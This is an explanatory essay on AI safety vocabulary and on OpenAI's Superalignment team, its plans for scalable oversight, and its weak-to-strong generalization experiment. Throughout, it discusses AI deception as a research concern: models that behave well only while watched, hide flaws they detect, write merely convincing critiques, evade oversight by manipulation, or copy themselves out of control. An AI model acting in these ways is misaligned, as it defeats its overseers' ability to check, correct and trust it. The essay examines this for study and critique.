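Critch and Krueger used "existential safety" in June 2020 to distinguish the survival of humanity from the safety of ordinary systems such as self-driving cars. They focused on extinction because it is concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. Critch widened the definition that November in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which defined the aim as preventing AI from posing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction" in moral significance. This definition could include a permanent dictatorship even if nobody died.

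The term names a result and does not assume that alignment is the way to get it. Critch's main reason for separating them was that alignment research usually considers one person with one AI system, while the world will contain many of both. He imagined society repeating some AI-related operation a million times and wanting to be just 55% sure that none of the repetitions causes a catastrophe. If each is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

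*p*^1,000,000 = 0.55, so *p* ≈ 0.9999994.

Each operation would have to be 99.99994% safe. At 99.9999%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 37%. Real risks are not independent, but the example shows why a method that seems reliable for one user may not be reliable enough for a society.

Critch also scored research areas by how much they help with existential safety. He gave 1 out of 10 to learning people's preferences, which is close to the centre of alignment as many researchers understand it. He gave 8 to holding AI developers and systems accountable, and also to interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Christiano objected that there is a direct case for alignment, because if developers have more control over what their systems try to do, fewer systems will competently do things that nobody wants. Critch replied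 that giving everyone a more powerful personal agent does not necessarily make society better able to survive.

They disagreed about how much alignment helps, but either way it is a separate goal from reducing existential risk. Krueger argued in 2023 that progress on each is possible without the other. People with obedient machines may still fight each other, while regulation, international agreements and better methods for checking whether a machine is trustworthy could reduce existential risk without changing any machine's motives.

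Some institutions have adopted the term "AI existential safety." The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research on how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and technical research that could make that risk extremely low. This includes work on stopping AI systems from deceiving their overseers or amassing resources. Work on preventing car crashes, reducing racial bias in predictions of who will reoffend, or making AI more competent does not automatically qualify, but it can if it is part of "a coherent plan" to reduce existential risk.

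That exception is sensible, but Christiano's complaint about broad definitions of alignment applies to it too. Researchers will disagree about which plans are coherent, and therefore about what counts as existential safety research, though the name at least makes clear what they are disagreeing about.

One forum participant complained that people shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety", which also covers self-driving cars. Others write "AI x-safety", though Dai said he had been using that interchangeably with "AI safety". Even the interview in which Critch explained the new vocabulary, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, appeared on the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast. Krueger now thinks "AI safety" is once again used as shorthand for existential safety, while also covering much else.

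### AI notkilleveryoneism

"AI notkilleveryoneism" is harder to shorten into something harmless. According to legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, which copies a Wiktionary entry, Yudkowsky coined the word in 2023. The entry doesn't identify the occasion, so the attribution still needs confirmation. The word was in use by 21 March that year, when MIRI published a post about "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The brackets suggest that readers might need the older word to understand the new one.

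Yudkowsky's reasons have to be partly inferred. Christiano mentions Yudkowsky's complaints about "linguistic drift" but was unsympathetic to them because Yudkowsky's own definition of alignment was so broad. In an article that same month, Yudkowsky distinguished perfect safety from safety in the sense of "not killing literally everyone", and thought that even this could reasonably take 30 years. The new name refers to the same low standard, and is hard to apply to something like a chatbot that has learned not to swear.

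Christiano called the proposal amusing and was willing to use the word for the part of existential safety concerned with the risk that an AI deliberately kills everyone. Someone else suggested renaming the Alignment Forum to an easier-to-say version of "Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism". The word would be awkward in a grant application or a law, and one forum user wrote a post complaining that it sounds dumb.

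Other objections concern the name's accuracy. One commenter thought people should avoid the name unless they were confident that misaligned AI would kill literally everyone. An AI that left a few thousand people alive under its permanent control would meet the goal in the name but still cause an existential catastrophe.

In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, Soares (2022) pointed out that people can already build AI systems too weak to destroy the world, and that the hard part is building one that is safe and also powerful enough to end the period in which some other AI might destroy the world. He thought that anyone who could do this with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people had probably solved most of the alignment problem, and could then lower the risk much further.

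### Aimability and goalcraft

The forum post *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes splitting the term in two. "Aimability" is creating AI systems that do what their creator, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. "Goalcraft" is creating the goals that we ultimately think would lead to the best outcomes. The post's main example of goalcraft is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for acting on what humankind would want after reflection.

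The post compares working on aimability and choosing goals to building a car engine and deciding where to drive. Different people can do these jobs, and it would be strange to call both of them "Gud Car Studies". The post also argues that the harder question of goals gets less attention because it has no name of its own, while almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability, where a researcher can improve a score and publish a paper.

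A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that if people could make AI pursue their intended goals, they would mostly use it to increase their own consumption. If so, aimability might not be enough. As evidence, he cited a breakdown of the median American household's spending in 2019, in which gifts and charity made up only 3.1%. Dai replied that people who become much richer may satisfy their selfish wants fairly easily and spend the rest on moral aims. Today's household budgets are weak evidence about how much richer people would spend their money, but the definition of aimability gives no reason to expect Dai's more hopeful outcome.

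The split works well for Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda, which looked for a machine that could reliably pursue any goal, even one as useless as making diamond. It works less well if Gabriel is right that some training methods suit some moral theories better than others, because the choice of method would then limit which moral theories a system could follow. The two words did not replace "alignment" in official reports or company announcements, which still used it in 2026.

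The proposed names give different verdicts on the three imaginary machines:

| Standard | Confined machine, with hostile goals | Obedient machine, whose operator wants to rule the world | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential safety | Passes only while the lock holds | Fails if the operator's rule would be permanent | Passes |
| Notkilleveryoneism | Passes only while the lock holds | Passes if the operator lets people live | Passes |
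| Aimability | Doubtful, because it does useful work only under constraint | Passes | Passes if it refuses what its maker wants it to refuse |
| Goalcraft | Fails | Fails | Depends on whether its maker chose good rules |

The obedient machine is the most useful test case for distinguishing "existential safety" from "notkilleveryoneism", which people often treat as formal and informal names for the same thing.

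### Intent, outcome and impact

A less ambitious proposal is to keep "alignment" and add a word in front. Critch distinguished "intent alignment", in which an AI tries to do what a person or institution wants, from "impact alignment", in which it succeeds. Impact alignment differs from Yudkowsky's outcome alignment. An AI that successfully helps a dictator is impact aligned with the dictator, but it is not outcome aligned, because running it does not have good results in the world.

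Critch expected the narrow meaning of "alignment" to drift relatively little because it was close to the word's ordinary meaning. He was partly right, since the 2026 definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" is close to his impact alignment. But he did not foresee how many people would use "aligned" for a chatbot that is polite or refuses requests.

Terms that add a qualifier to "alignment" can change meaning too. In 2023 Krueger distinguished an AI that does what people want from one that tries to, and used "intent alignment" only for the second. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he defines the term as "the AI behaves as intended", although he insists in the same essay that alignment is about what an AI wants and not what it can do. An assistant that tries to do what people want but fails is intent-aligned by his earlier definition but not by his later one.

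Bensinger said he had "basically given up" on getting everyone to use "AI alignment" the same way. He thought the best people could do was specify intent or outcome alignment whenever the difference mattered. He still defended having a term for outcomes. In reply to someone who thought "aligned" should mean having good intentions, he pointed out that two countries can be aligned without caring about each other as much as they care about themselves.

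The other person answered that it would be odd to call an AI aligned if it craved murdering everyone and merely knew it wouldn't get away with it. Bensinger thought this sounded like a lot of political alliances.

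## What OpenAI meant by superalignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), posed the problem as a question: "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" It said superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

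Leike and Sutskever wanted new methods because preference training depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. TIME's 2023 profile of Leike gives the example of a chief executive who asks a future model, GPT-6, how to maximize her company's profits. GPT-6 gives her a plan that is too complex for her to evaluate. It might make the company rich, or it might help GPT-6 gain power for its own purposes, and she can't tell which before she carries it out.

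Leike described the same problem in terms of training in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Human ratings teach a model to avoid the mistakes that humans would find, but its makers want it to avoid all the mistakes it can detect. The difference is small when answers are easy to check, but otherwise a model can get high ratings while making mistakes that nobody notices.

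### An old phrase, shortened

The word "superalignment" hardly appears in the announcement. Leike and Sutskever used it in the title and in the team's name, but they called the problem "superintelligence alignment", a term they used five times. The Decoder's news report on the launch, *Superalignment*, also describes the team's subject as superintelligence alignment.

Soares and Fallenstein had already used the phrase "superintelligence alignment" five times in MIRI's first agenda, which ends with a call for people to study "superintelligence alignment as soon as possible". A copy of the agenda that contains the phrase cites reports dated 2015, so it may be a slightly revised version of the paper MIRI released in December 2014. Either way, the phrase is more than eight years older than OpenAI's team.

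"Superalignment" therefore seems to be short for "superintelligence alignment". Leike had been thinking about alignment for more than a decade, since reading Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, so he may have seen the longer phrase in MIRI's work. But anyone who needed a name for aligning a superintelligence could have come up with the same phrase.

Within weeks of the launch, Leike told Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that the team chose its name to emphasize that it was trying to align superintelligence, and didn't mean to suggest that OpenAI's other alignment work didn't matter. In 2022, OpenAI's alignment team had two parts. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, especially GPT-4, while "scalable alignment" worked on problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT became a big product, the practical work moved to other teams and grew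 to involve probably more than a hundred people. The scalable part became the Superalignment team.

This is good evidence, because Leike co-led the team and was speaking soon after it was named. It partly supports hollerith's claim that OpenAI introduced the word to distinguish the original concept from newer senses of "alignment". The name did separate research on future systems from work on chatbots, and the announcement describes the team's work as additional to OpenAI's efforts to make "current models like ChatGPT" safer.

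However, Leike was distinguishing two jobs that OpenAI had called alignment, and he did not say that the word fit one better than the other. OpenAI kept using it for both. The announcement lists RLHF, which was used to train chatbots, among "our current techniques for aligning AI".

### Compared with MIRI's definition

If superalignment was the original concept under a new name, it should match MIRI's definition of 2014.

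| | MIRI, 2014 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems covered** | Smarter than humans | "Much smarter than humans" |
| **Target** | Reliably pursuing beneficial goals | Following human intent |
| **Danger mentioned** | "Catastrophic damage" | Disempowerment or extinction of humanity |

OpenAI and MIRI were concerned with nearly the same systems. Leike and Sutskever explained in a footnote that they wrote "superintelligence" rather than "AGI" to stress a much higher level of ability. The two groups' motives were also similar, though OpenAI was more explicit and mentioned extinction, which MIRI's agenda does not.

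The target is different, because what people intend can be harmful. OpenAI's wording is much closer to the 2018 paper in which Leike and his colleagues asked how to make agents behave as their users intend. Superalignment is roughly that definition applied to the superintelligent machines that worried MIRI.

The announcement doesn't specify whose intent a superintelligence should follow. Leike told Filan that his team wanted to find out how to align one AI system with "one set of human values". He considered the choice of values a separate question, and thought society needed a fair process for answering it. He described a future in which AI systems are aligned with corporations that are not aligned with humanity, and everything goes wrong while the economic figures look good. Such systems would not be aligned under MIRI's definition, because their goals are not beneficial.

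Leike said that "AI doesn't kill literally everyone" was too low a bar, and that he wanted a future in which people flourish. But he saw technical alignment as one of several things needed to get there, alongside good government and protection against misuse. In Yudkowsky's broad definition, by contrast, nobody has solved alignment until the outcome is good.

The word "follow" is also somewhat ambiguous. Leike told 80,000 Hours that his team's job was to distinguish a system that truly wants to act as humans intend from one that only pretends to while people are watching. The two look exactly alike when observed. Leike's account of superalignment was therefore about motive, as Christiano's definition of alignment is, though the announcement's question could be read as about behaviour alone.

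hollerith was right that OpenAI used the name to set research on superintelligence apart. But what it named was not the original concept, because the goal had changed from benefit to intent.

### An automated alignment researcher

OpenAI's team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, then run many copies of it to work out how to align more capable systems, rather than have people align a superintelligence directly. Leike pointed out that if machines do 99% of the tasks in a research project, the same number of people can produce about 100 times as much research.

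The first step was to train such a system on work that people find hard to judge. One method, called scalable oversight, uses AI to help people evaluate AI. For example, a person might never find a bug in a long program written by a model, but if a second model points it out, the person can fairly easily check that it is real.

Filan worried that the second model might instead learn to write criticisms that merely sound convincing to people. Leike agreed the concern was serious and suggested a way to measure part of it. Researchers take an answer, secretly add a flaw, and train a model to tell the flawed version from the original. They then ask the model to criticize the flawed version. If it can identify that version 95% of the time but mentions the flaw in only 40% of its criticisms, it can detect many problems that it isn't reporting. A small gap between the two rates would be more reassuring.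 The test relies on the added flaws being like the ones a dangerous model would hide, which is hard to know in advance.

The second step was validation, or checking whether the trained system is aligned. Leike wanted to keep these checks separate from the training, because a model trained on a test may learn to pass it without being aligned. One possible check was to use interpretability research to look for evidence inside a model that it is planning to deceive people.

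Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its checks caught them. Leike did not want to create anything dangerous. A model might, for example, secretly aim to get a person to say a certain catchphrase, which would require deception but do no harm if it succeeded.

One objection is that the plan is circular. Filan argued that a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and understand misalignment very well, and that a machine with all these abilities might already be dangerous. He asked what would be left for that machine to solve if people could already align it.

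Leike answered that the machine could work on small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, so it would not need long-term goals of its own. It also would not have to compete with other companies' products, so the team could accept a less capable system if it was safer. Its first job would be to align a slightly better version of itself, which should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence.

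These answers are reasonable for individual tasks but less convincing for a research programme that machines run almost entirely. Filan pointed out that deciding which experiment to do next seems to require an idea of what the whole project is for. Leike thought the question was empirical, because nobody knew the order in which models would acquire the useful and the dangerous skills. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed OpenAI's commitment of resources but did not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier rather than harder.

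Leike told Filan that on the four-year schedule, the team should have a good idea by mid-2025 of which methods would work, the automated researcher should be mostly finished by mid-2026, and it should have helped to solve the problem by mid-2027. According to the announcement, solving the problem included convincing other experts that it had been solved. Leike said that if the team missed its goal, it would have to tell the public.

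### Weak-to-strong generalization

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023) reported the team's best-known experiment, in which a small model supervised a large one. The small model stood in for humans and the large one for a superintelligence, because nobody could yet study humans supervising a real one.

The strong model might copy its supervisor's mistakes, because the training rewards this. But a model trained on a lot of text may already be able to do the task, in which case even a poor supervisor only has to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues wanted to find out which effect was stronger.

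For each task, they trained three models:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They had the small model answer new questions, mistakes included, and trained a large model on those answers. This was the student.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. This was the ceiling.

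Their measure was the share of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, then the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, or half the gap. The score would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor, and 1 if it did as well as the same model trained on correct answers. A student that recovers half the gap in this example still gets 30% of the questions wrong, compared with 20% at the ceiling.

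Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a supervisor at roughly the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The researchers then changed the training to also reward GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, which made it less likely to copy a label that differed from its own answer. With this change, it typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap, which in the example above would mean getting almost 76% of the questions right.

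The results were much worse on predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, the task that matters most for RLHF. No single method worked well on all three kinds of task. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research, which supported OpenAI's stated reason for setting up the team. They presented their methods as evidence that progress was possible and did not recommend using them in practice.

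"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also described two ways in which the experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, a superintelligence will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, so it could easily learn to imitate its supervisors' errors. GPT-4 may have been worse at predicting a small model's errors, and so less likely to copy them. Second, GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do these tasks well. A superintelligence would have abilities that no human had demonstrated, and these might be harder to bring out.

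The researchers also had the correct answers and checked their methods against them many times, though they left GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of these checks. People supervising a superintelligence would have no such answers for the hardest questions.

Another limitation is that the experiment measures accuracy, not motive. A deceptive model could recover the whole gap by answering every test question correctly and still plan to behave differently later. Encouraging a student model to favour its own answers over its supervisor's helps when the supervisor is mistaken, but would be a bad idea if the student had bad aims. The method therefore addresses how to get a capable model to use its knowledge when its supervisor has less, but not Leike's other question of how to tell a helpful system from one that is only pretending to help.

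Burns and colleagues used "superalignment" to mean the problem of how weak supervisors can control models much smarter than them. OpenAI had given the name to a team in July, and by December it had become a technical term. Other researchers continued this line of work after the team was gone. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) starts from the same three models and the same measure.

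### The missing computing power

The team lasted less than a year. Leike left in May 2024, accusing OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and OpenAI disbanded the team. According to TIME, Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked him and said the company was committed to doing more.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was less definite than it sounded. TIME describes it as 20% of OpenAI's total computing resources, but OpenAI had promised 20% of what it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Leike said in 2023 that this covered everything the company already had or had ordered. If its computing power later grew fivefold, the promised amount would be 4% of the new total. A sceptical listener raised this point with 80,000 Hours soon after the launch.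 Leike replied that the better comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, which the commitment far exceeded.

He also told 80,000 Hours that the computing power was for solving the problem and not necessarily for his team, since another team might take over a method once it was ready to run on a large scale. OpenAI could therefore have given the Superalignment team very little computing power in its first year and still claimed to be on schedule. But a team that can't run its experiments is unlikely to develop methods for others to scale up. Leike was well placed to know what his team lacked, and Altman did not dispute his account in the reply TIME reported.

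### The word after the team

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he has co-led a team called Alignment Science. He describes his aim there as solving "the hard problem of alignment", by which he means training AI to follow human intent on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate. This is much the same problem that OpenAI called superalignment. OpenAI also referred to its "alignment" standards when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. That is weak evidence that it had dropped the word "superalignment", since it was judging an existing model and not a superintelligence.

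"Superalignment" stayed in use in academic papers, but its meaning soon began to change. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) credits OpenAI with the term but gives its own definition. It defines superalignment as designing methods that let a model learn from "noisy" (unreliably labeled) data when a task is too complex for human experts to label well and the model is stronger than the experts.

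This definition covers many more systems than OpenAI's. Huang and colleagues give programming contests as one example of a task that is too hard to supervise, and a model could beat experts at those contests while still being far from a superintelligence. They think people have already seen superhuman intelligence in many tasks. They mention risks to humanity as a reason for the work, but their definition is about bad labels, so a company could work on superalignment simply to get a better programming assistant.

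Huang and colleagues also want people to do much less supervising. In their proposed system, an attacker writes questions to expose a model's weaknesses, the model answers them, and a critic explains what is wrong with the answers so that the model can improve. Human experts check only a small proportion of cases. They aim to align models with "human values", whereas OpenAI wrote of human intent.

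*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) moves further from OpenAI's version. It treats human oversight as only half of the solution, because a superintelligence might evade oversight by deceiving or manipulating people. The other half is to make the machine itself inclined to choose safe actions and put human interests first in moral dilemmas. People and machines would adjust to each other over time as human morality develops. Although the paper uses OpenAI's word, its meaning is closer to MIRI's idea of beneficial goals than OpenAI's definition was.

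"Superalignment" acquired several meanings within two years, much as "alignment" had over a longer period. The prefix still indicated very capable machines, but it didn't specify what those machines should do or how capable they had to be.

### The three test cases

Aligning the polite chatbot was not part of superalignment as OpenAI used the word, because the chatbot is not much smarter than humans and other teams at OpenAI were responsible for it. Leike hoped that his team's methods would help align the company's next models, but mainly as a sign that the research was on the right track. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, aligning the chatbot might count as superalignment for any task on which it outperforms human experts.

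The confined machine is smart enough to fall within the scope of superalignment. It has hostile goals but does useful work, so it appears to follow human intent, and its makers can be said to control it as long as it stays confined. Leike would not have accepted this as success. His validation tests were supposed to detect a machine that behaves well only because it can't escape, and one of the dangers he most wanted to prevent was "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its makers' control.

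OpenAI's question doesn't rule out a machine that is much smarter than humans and sincerely follows the intent of an operator who wants to rule the world. The announcement lists misuse among the risks that other people at OpenAI were working on. Leike has also said that aligned systems wouldn't let themselves be misused if they could help it, so this machine would have to refuse its operator. But then it must be following someone else's intent or some standard of its own, and the announcement doesn't specify whose intent or what standard.
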